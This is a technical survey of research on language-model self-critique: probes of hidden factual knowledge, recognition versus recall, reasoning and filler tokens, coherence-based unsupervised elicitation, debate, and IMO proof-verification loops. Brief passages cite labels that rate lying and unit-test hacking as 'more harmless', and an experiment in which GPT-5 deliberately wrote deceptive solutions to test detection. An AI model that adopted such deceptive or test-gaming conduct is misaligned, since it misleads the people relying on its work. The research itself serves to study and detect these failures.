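Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them orders only three pairs correctly, or two after adjusting for length, because the model is very likely to write "BMW". The verdict is much more favourable to "Volvo Buses", but it gives "BMW Group" the same score and ranks "BMW" above "Volvo". Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

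But all the probe's scores are below one half, so a cutoff at one half would reject every answer, including the correct ones. $K$ measures only how the answers are ranked. A good ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but a loop that has to decide whether to keep its only answer also needs a usable cutoff.

In 1,000 samples, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", though it did write "Volvo". A self-critique loop that picked the sampled answer with the highest "True" verdict would return "BMW Group", while one that could use the probe would return "Volvo", which counts as correct.

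### A thousand samples per question

The full study covered three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four types of question because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Each model answered every question once at temperature zero and 1,000 times at a higher temperature. If the dataset's answer never came up, which happened on 64% of the questions, the researchers added it to the candidates. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers, and a manual check found that its accuracy was above 99%.

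The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any output score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to $K$ rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral.

The "True" verdict outperformed both other output scores in every combination. So these models recognise more facts than they tend to state, and their activations contain more information than their verdicts reveal. The gap between activations and verdicts was small for Llama, largely because its verdicts were good.

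For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in those samples. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model's probability of writing the dataset's answer must also be below 1%. The Volvo question isn't one of these cases, because "Volvo" appeared among the sampled answers.

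In the sharpening theorem's terms, the model has very poor coverage of these answers. Even an answer it wrote 0.3% of the time would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

The next table gives the share of questions each model got right, in percent, when the researchers used different methods to choose the final answer:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
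|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero (greedy decoding) | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's top answer | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's top answer, with the correct one added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle (picks any correct sample) | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

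The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points, or about 12%. Adding the missing correct answers to the list raised accuracy by another 8.3 points. A loop that only chooses from the list can't achieve this second gain, because it never produces the missing answers. Revision could, but only if the critique led the model to produce them.

The oracle's score is far above the probe's because a model often wrote a correct answer that the probe didn't rank first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that names hundreds of record labels will sometimes name the right one by chance.

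A large gap in $K$ also doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the most hidden knowledge of the three models, but the probe raised its accuracy by only one point. If the probe scores a correct answer above nine out of ten wrong ones, $K$ is high, but the probe still picks the wrong answer that scored highest.

### Whether the probe finds facts or learns them

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with known answers and used about 200 more to choose which layer's activations to read. An unaided loop has no such labels, and it can't use a classifier that someone else has trained to read its activations. Self-critique may therefore be unable to use what the probe detects. The "True" verdict, which an unaided loop can obtain, is a fairer measure of what a critic could use. The accuracy table leaves out this verdict, but the two unaided methods it includes, taking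 the most common or the most probable answer, gained about one point over greedy decoding.

The probe could also have learned the facts from its labelled training data rather than found them in the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training set. For marriages, where one person can be both a subject and an answer, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. The probe performed almost as well with half the training questions, which would be odd if it depended on facts learned in training.

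They also chose the training answers to keep the probe from learning something other than correctness. If the wrong answers were ones the model would never write, the probe might learn to detect improbable answers. If they used whatever the model wrote, most of the right answers would come from questions the model could answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe might then learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. So they used only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They didn't test whether the other two methods would have caused these problems.

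This design should make the most striking result less likely. The right answers in training were ones the model was very likely to write, so a probe that merely favoured probable answers would have ranked the right answers the model never wrote near the bottom.

One smaller doubt is that the probe could have learned which record labels are usually right, since the same label is the right answer for many musicians. That can't explain the gap on marriages, where answers rarely repeat. Another doubt is that the probe could have learned to score tidy names higher, because the right answers in training matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling and may have looked untidier. This would also raise the score of the dataset's answer in the test. But many of the wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are equally tidy, so this could account for only part of the effect.

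### How the gap arises in training

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced the origin of such gaps using 150 invented facts, all new to the models. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, drawn from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, the researchers asked for the cure, and separately asked whether a proposed cure was right.

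All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. For part of the training, they judged proposed answers well above chance but hardly ever produced the right answer. This gap between recognising and stating facts later closed in most models, but the smallest Phi model still had one at the end. The training loss fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

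The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and stabilised, at a higher level in the larger models. A model can therefore recognise a fact but fail to state it either because it saw the fact too few times or because later training interfered with it.

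In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models soon stated only the new answer, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong, and real news often leaves this out too. A critic in this state would approve either answer, so self-critique couldn't correct an outdated one.

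To see whether the same thing happens in frontier models, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The index gets the most press coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events generally get more than old ones. When a result had very little coverage, the models could neither state nor recognise it. With more coverage, they could recognise it but often not state it, and with plenty they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for the index and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

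For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither.

These percentages overstate the gap, because guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost 0% when the model must state a score. For example, the smallest GPT 5.4 model stated none of the results correctly and judged 39% of proposals correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet the gap between these figures is wider than for the larger models.

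The frontier models also showed traces of the confusion between old and new answers. When asked which song held a given place in the US singles chart in a certain week, they rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later.

### The null result on trivia

Song and colleagues found near-zero gains on trivia. Davidson and colleagues explain this by saying that trivia questions concern well-covered facts, which models have become as good at stating as at recognising.

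This can't be the whole explanation, since even the best Qwen-2 model in that experiment was right only 41.5% of the time. If its ability to state the facts had caught up completely, it would have got most of them right. More plausibly, on most questions the model could either both state and recognise the answer or do neither, and a filter doesn't help in either case.

The two experiments also used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues created theirs by altering the right answers, for example by moving basketball scores up or down by one to ten points. In a self-critique loop, the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, like "BMW" for the Volvo B58, which it may accept as correct. Their tests also gave the model the right answer to accept, whereas a model in a self-critique loop has to produce it first.

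So the results are compatible. When shown the right answer, models can recognise many facts they fail to state. They gain much less when they have to choose among their own answers, as the one-point gains from unaided selection in *Inside-Out* also suggest.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, often called thinking, before they reply. It is easy to see why this helps with arithmetic, but less clear why it should help with a question like where the band Oasis played their first gig.

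Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much it helps on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. They counted a fact as known only if the model also answered four questions correctly, each more than half the time. Two questions followed the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

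The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, but only 11–12% with thinking. For models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The reverse questions illustrate recognition without recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions followed the article's direction and 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. With thinking, GPT-5's nine-point gap shrank to two points. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out some of the knowledge that seems hidden in a model's activations.

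In the models trained to reason, thinking made correct answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, which suggests that it doesn't help simply by varying the answers until a right one turns up. It also recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the models hadn't stored according to the storage test, and the test may have been wrong about some of those. These results fit the view that thinking gives access to facts already in the weights, though inference from related facts might produce a similar pattern.

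Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Qwen3-32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched on and off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, for up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. If reasoning had only made the models give already likely answers more often, pass@100 would have changed little. Reasoning therefore brought up right answers that the models had almost no chance of giving without it.

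Some of the gain does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. It also answered 2018 after the repeated sentence, but was wrong when the sentence appeared only once. The extra tokens apparently allow more computation before the model answers. On one of the two sets of questions, though, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

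The table shows Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on single attempts, in percent. The last two rows are simulations of what would happen if someone kept only certain workings:

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only workings that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only workings whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

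Filler accounts for most of the gain from reasoning on a single attempt, but the content matters more over many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while a similarly long list of filler did much worse. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after reading its own list of the earlier ones.

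Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. The researchers checked every recalled fact with a web search and found that 41.4% of the workings with only correct facts led to a right answer on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared workings for the same question. An unaided loop couldn't use the search, so it couldn't achieve the result in the last row of the table unless the model can judge whether its recalled facts are true. The loop could, in principle, prefer workings that recall some facts over those that recall none.

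Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall of index values, scores and lottery numbers almost unchanged, which seems to contradict the earlier results. Their comparison had no condition without reasoning, so it can't show what the first few hundred tokens contribute. A lack of related facts may also explain the result, since lottery numbers have few that could help a model recall them. Hoibalbali also has few related facts, and the models could recognise it before they could name it, even though the prompts told them to reason first.

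A fixed instruction can improve how a model searches its memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step significantly improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. They then trained models on a set of trivia questions, using an answer key. Scores on that set rose by 9.9%, and scores on four other sets rose by 0.6% to 4.2%, which suggests that the models learned something general about how to look for facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary chat models recall nearly as well as reasoning models on some tasks if the prompt tells them to work through related items first.

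A review can therefore help a model recover a forgotten fact without finding any fault in the first answer. If a model immediately answers wrongly, writes a review, and then gets the answer right, the review may have identified the error, mentioned a helpful related fact, or only supplied a few hundred tokens of extra computation. Experimenters can separate these explanations by letting the model reason before its first answer, and by replacing the review with filler of the same length.

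## Making a model's answers to many questions agree

A model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Both answers depend on the same fact, so a loop that compares them could use the stronger answer to correct the weaker one. Coherence is how well a model's answers to many questions predict and fit one another. Several methods are designed to make a model more accurate by searching for a coherent set of answers without labels.

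### Two questions that share an answer

Suppose a model has to say which of two composers was older and, separately, which was younger. It gives the true answer to the first question 45% of the time and to the second 80% of the time. If it answers them independently, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | "Younger" answer true | "Younger" answer false |
|---|---|---|
| "Older" answer true | 0.36 | 0.09 |
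| "Older" answer false | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The most probable combination contradicts itself, because it names the same composer as both older and younger. The two answers must be both true or both false, and those combinations have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.11. The true answers therefore have a probability of 0.36/0.47, or 77%. With no outside information, the true answer to the first question has risen from 45% to 77%, making it more probable than the false one, while the true answer to the second has slipped from 80% to 77%.

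This calculation assumes that the two answers rest on separate evidence. Suppose instead that the second question only rewords the first, and the model answers both from the same faint memory, which is right 45% of the time. Combining the answers then amounts to sharpening a single answer by squaring its probabilities. The weights are 0.2025 for the true answer and 0.3025 for the false one, so the probability of the true answer falls to 40%.

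Whether the composer example counts as elicitation depends on what it means for a model to "already have" an answer. Asked which composer is older, the model names the wrong one at temperature zero. It also doesn't recognise the right answer, if recognising it means scoring it above the alternative when given only that question. But it can derive the right answer from its other reply and the meanings of "older" and "younger". The example is therefore elicitation if having an answer includes being able to derive it, and it is a counterexample to the claim that a loop can only favour answers the model already recognises.

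A defender of that claim could say that recognising a fact under any wording is enough to count as knowing it. This reply is fair for two phrasings of one fact, but less convincing when the answers constrain each other only through several steps of inference, as the cells of a Sudoku grid do.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply the idea to thousands of questions at once. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, and labels each one true or false. It scores a set of labels $D$ by

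$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$. The sum, called mutual predictability, measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled claims as examples. $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as "two different answers to one question cannot both be true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

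One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. The rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the two that apply one standard to both pairs, which are the correct labelling and its exact opposite, where lying and hacking are labelled more harmless. The choice between these two depends only on the model's understanding of "harmless".

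Trying every labelling of 2,000 claims is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, it tries the permitted labels for the conflicting pair and keeps the best-scoring ones.
4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it accepts the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

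The algorithm can return to a claim and relabel it, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on one task, accuracy dropped only moderately. But starting with the model's own immediate verdict on every claim often worked badly, because the search got stuck near those verdicts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama base models on the resulting labels and tested them on new claims. The table gives their accuracy in percent, next to that of the same models trained on other labels:

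| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this arithmetic solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true or a misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

In the last row, the human labels came from one annotator per item, while the test used a majority vote of four people. That explains how ICM could beat the human labels. On the blog posts, human judges were right only 60% of the time.

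Without any examples, the base models had scored 48% on the arithmetic task and 60% on the misconceptions task. ICM therefore raised these scores a great deal, and correct labels raised them hardly any further. This suggests that the correct labels, like ICM, mostly elicited what the models had learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training text contained the benchmark answers, though they argue that the low initial scores make memorisation less of a worry.

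In all these tasks the model judges answers it has been given. The results show that a model can recognise far more than its immediate verdicts reveal, but not that coherence helps it produce an answer it hasn't been given.

### Where the search fails

Wen and colleagues tested the method's limits with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They used ICM to label which of two poems was better, always counting the sun poem as correct. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

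The score itself can cause another failure, in which every claim gets the same label, because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. When the researchers removed the consistency rule, this nearly always happened to ICM on the task of comparing replies, but rarely on the misconceptions.

They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, another Anthropic model scored this assistant about the same as one trained on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The human labels produced a better reward model, which grades the assistant's replies during training. On two hard test sets, most reward models scored near chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Here the human labels seem to have taught the model something that coherence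 couldn't bring out.

### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, which the model can compute by taking the questions in sequence:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid q_n,\; q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}, a_{n-1}\big)$$

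The negative of $\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers using the model's predictions, so a coherent set of answers compresses well.

The most coherent set of answers is not always the one with the most right answers. In their example, a model gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the rest evenly among four combinations, in which the burger has mustard or some other sauce and the fries have ketchup or some other sauce. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, but mayonnaise on both is more likely than mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, by 30% to 17.5%. Choosing the most coherent pair raises the chance of getting both answers right, but it lowers the expected accuracy on each question from 35% to 30%.

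Unlike $\chi$, ICM's mutual predictability scores each answer given all the others, including later ones, so it can reward circular support. Suppose the probability of mayonnaise on both were 1%. Each mayonnaise answer would predict the other with certainty, so the pair would get the highest possible mutual predictability. Its coherence would be very low, because the first mayonnaise answer has a log probability of −6.6 bits. With many loosely related questions, the two measures should be closer, since a few more examples hardly change the predictions.

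The definition also requires that the order of the questions make no difference. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, and Qiu and colleagues know of no bound on the error. In the composer example, suppose the model always makes its second answer match its first. It gets both answers right 45% of the time if it starts with the "older" question and 80% of the time if it starts with the "younger" one. A model that contradicts itself may have no single joint likelihood to maximise.

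### Gibbs sampling, debate and bootstrapping

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to find coherent sets of answers. The algorithm picks a question at random, draws a new answer from the model with the current answers to all the other questions in the prompt, and repeats. Before each draw, it can raise the probabilities of the possible answers to a power $\beta$. If every set of answers is reachable, then in the long run each set appears in proportion to its joint probability raised to that power. A high $\beta$ therefore favours the most coherent sets.

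The sampler can take a very large number of steps to reach its long-run behaviour. In the sauce example, if each of the four missing combinations has a probability of 1%, taken evenly from the non-mayonnaise pairs, a sampler that currently has ketchup on the fries will switch the burger to mayonnaise about 3% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, the chance falls to about one in 150,000. A higher $\beta$ favours the best set more strongly but also makes it harder to reach from other sets.

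In a debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a proposition, and each rewrites its argument in response to the other. Qiu and colleagues point out that this is Gibbs sampling with two questions, "why is this correct?" and "why is this incorrect?", which is true if the two sides take turns. They extend the result to debaters who rewrite simultaneously, but it fails in that case because each new argument responds to one that the other side has just replaced. For example, two debaters who each adopt the other's last position would swap positions forever. Even when the debaters take turns, the result shows only that their arguments come to fit each other, not that a judge who reads them will pick the right side.

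Bootstrapping is simpler. The model answers the questions one after another, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. At $\beta = 1$ this samples exactly from the joint distribution, and the approximation gets worse as $\beta$ moves away from 1. The model can't correct an early mistake, so in the composer example its answer to the first question would also determine its answer to the second.

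Qiu and colleagues tried an approximate form of Gibbs sampling on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 100 school arithmetic problems per run. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on problems outside the loop. To keep the runs stable, the researchers had to draw half of the new answers using only the starting prompt. Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around round 20, but identifying the peak requires an answer key. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompting, so the loop may have recovered little more than a good prompt would.

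### How close the model must be to the truth

Coherence helps only if the model's joint probabilities favour the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for a method that maximises accuracy on $N$ labelled answers while penalising incoherent sets. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi^* + \log_2 e$$

where $\chi^*$ is the coherence of the fully correct set of answers. The more probable the model finds the correct set, the better the guarantee. A related theorem shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model whose predictions lie closest to the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation anyone has, because it has learned from the largest sample.

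The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 correct answers a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The correct set then takes 152 bits to describe. With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees only 21% accuracy, although the model would get every answer right at temperature zero.

An unaided loop has no labels, so the formula guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for the conjecture that pretraining has already supplied the labels, and that maximising coherence alone is therefore nearly equivalent to maximising it with labels.

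Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a guarantee that needs no labels. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent questions, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. Their method replaces the original model $\pi_0$ with the closest coherent one, $\hat\pi$. If $\pi^*$ is an ideal model, then averaged over questions,

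$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) - D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

So the new model is closer to the ideal by at least the distance it moved. If the two composer questions are equally common, the closest coherent model gives the true answers a probability of 64%, which is lower than the 77% from multiplying the probabilities. The average surprise at the truth falls from 0.74 bits to 0.63.

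The theorem assumes that the ideal model is coherent, though a weaker version allows small departures from coherence. It also assumes that the permitted models form a convex set, meaning any blend of two permitted models is also permitted. Someone also has to specify which questions are equivalent. "Which company makes the B58?" and "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" look like paraphrases, but the first could refer to BMW's engine, so forcing their answers to agree could create an error.

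### Sets of answers that agree and are false

The obvious objection to all these methods is that beliefs can be consistent and false. In the composer example, the model's confident answer could be the wrong one. The model would then give the true answer 55% of the time on the first question and 20% on the second. Multiplying the probabilities and removing the contradictions leaves 0.11 for both answers being true and 0.36 for both being false. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability of the true answer to the first question falls from 55% to 23%. At temperature zero, the model would therefore get both questions wrong, although it answered the first correctly before the adjustment.

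Mohri and colleagues' theorem still holds in this case. The closest coherent model gives the true answers a probability of 36%, and the average surprise at the truth falls from 1.59 bits to 1.49. The model is closer to the ideal by the theorem's measure because it is less confident in its worst error, but its accuracy drops from 50% to zero. The theorem rules out an increase in average surprise, but not a fall in accuracy or a worse answer to a particular question. It doesn't cover the multiplied probabilities, which raise the average surprise to 2.10 bits.

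Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has learned too much for most false systems of belief to look coherent. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with thousands of other things in the model's training data. They offer some evidence from an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one alone. But the honest solutions raised each other's probability more, so a score based on that effect favoured them. Invented errors may be an easy case, however, because a model with a real misconception has reason to repeat the same mistake across related problems, while a model inventing errors has little reason to.

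They also give a condition for coherence to work, which is that the correct set must be more probable than the average set drawn from the model. This condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a model gives 50% to one false set of answers, 40% to the true set and 10% to another false set. The true set has a negative log probability of 1.32 bits, which is lower than the average of 1.36, so it meets the condition. But the most coherent set is still the false one with 50%.

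Answers can also come to agree on something other than truth. Qiu and colleagues ran Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve science questions and four emotional ones. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they picked a setup that showed the effect clearly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar problem on LIAR, a set of political statements. The methods were meant to label factual correctness, but all except one gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception combined several classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

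More questions can help a model recover the true answer if they bring in separate evidence. Suppose the misled model also writes down both composers' birth years, and these put the right composer first 90% of the time. The weights become 0.099 for the true set and 0.036 for the false one, so the probability of the true answer rises to 73%. But if the model learned those years from the same mistaken source, they will match the error and make it look better supported.

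## Checking and revising proofs of Mathematical Olympiad problems

Each statement in a mathematical proof must follow from the ones before it, whereas answers to separate questions can agree with each other and all be false. A critic can check a proof step by step without learning any new facts, so if a self-critique loop can add anything, the gain should show up in proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which school students try to solve six new problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Graders give each written proof up to seven points.

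### From a first draft to five clean reviews

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried the 2025 problems on three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each run, one model did all the work, and the researchers switched off web search, code and all other tools. The procedure has six steps:

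1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching the right final answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't finish.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a new prompt, the model acts as an examiner and lists every fault in the solution.
4. Optionally, the model goes through the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, then returns to step 3.
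6. The procedure accepts a solution if it passes the examination five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The examiner sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks any independent parts. After a gap, it treats the step as true and continues checking. The list of faults therefore identifies the parts of the proof that the model can keep, which a verdict of only "wrong" would not.

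With each model, the procedure solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which matches 36 of the 42 points rather than five of the six problems (83.3%). Their baseline comes from *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests as soon as the problems are out. For the baseline, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked the most promising one for human grading. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

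### Who graded the proofs

Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their IMO proofs. Their main evidence is the proofs themselves, which they published in full. In a reply quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, someone apparently on the team says they spent time carefully checking the solutions. Comparing their result with the baseline therefore means comparing the researchers' own grading with independent grading.

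They also ran the procedure "some number of times" without giving the number, so readers can't tell how much more computation it used than generating 32 drafts. If the runs produced several accepted proofs and a person picked among them, that choice was outside help.

In the first experiments, Gemini's prompts suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed these hints, and Gemini still solved both problems, though it needed more computation. They conclude that the hints only narrowed the search. That is plausible, but in an unaided loop the model has to choose the method itself, so only the later runs test unaided self-critique.

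MathArena provided better evidence by running the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code was released. The procedure scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human competitors. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. The test doesn't separate the effect of criticism from that of extra computation, but it does rule out generous grading by the procedure's designers.

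### Keeping the steps that work

Suppose a proof needs four steps, and each draft has an independent 10% chance of getting each step right. On average, only one draft in 10,000 gets all four right. Among 32 drafts, the chance of at least one complete proof is about 0.3%, so even a perfect judge would almost never have a correct proof to choose.

Now suppose that a critic judges every step correctly and the model keeps the ones that are right. If the model works on one missing step at a time, it needs about ten tries per step, or 40 in all. If it retries all the missing steps in every revision, it needs about 20 versions on average, and one draft followed by 31 revisions gives a complete proof 87% of the time. The model is no better than before at finding any single step, but with three correct steps already in its prompt, it completes the proof 10% of the time instead of 0.01%.

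Revision also gives the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per response, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft. They noticed clear improvement in step 2, before the examiner had listed any faults. Some of the advantage over independent drafts may therefore come from continuing to work on the problem, with or without a critique.

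The example assumes that the model can find each step separately. If every draft starts from the same wrong idea, the drafts may contain nothing worth keeping. This may have happened with Problem 6, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini found an easy upper bound of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number would work. Its proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, which is false because a tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

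### When the critic misjudges steps

Suppose instead that the model works through the four steps in order and moves on as soon as the critic accepts its attempt at the current step. The critic accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. In the table, a try is one attempt at one step.

| Wrong steps accepted | Average tries per finished proof | Finished proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
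| 0% | 40 | 100% |
| 1% | 37 | 71% |
| 5% | 28 | 23% |
| 10% | 21 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 14 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 4 | 0.01% |

In the last row, the critic accepts everything, so the loop is equivalent to independent drafting. At 20%, the loop produces a correct proof about once every 880 tries, compared with once every 40,000 for independent drafts. But 98% of its finished proofs are wrong, and the critic has approved every step in them. An unaided loop therefore stops being able to identify correct proofs long before it stops finding them more often than independent drafting does.

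A critic can also reject correct steps. Suppose each revision finds a missing step 10% of the time and spoils a correct one 10% of the time. The same recursion that describes accuracy under repeated revision shows that each step ends up correct half the time, so all four are correct in about 6% of versions. If revision spoils correct steps 90% of the time, the model is in effect starting from scratch each time, and the share falls back to 0.01%.

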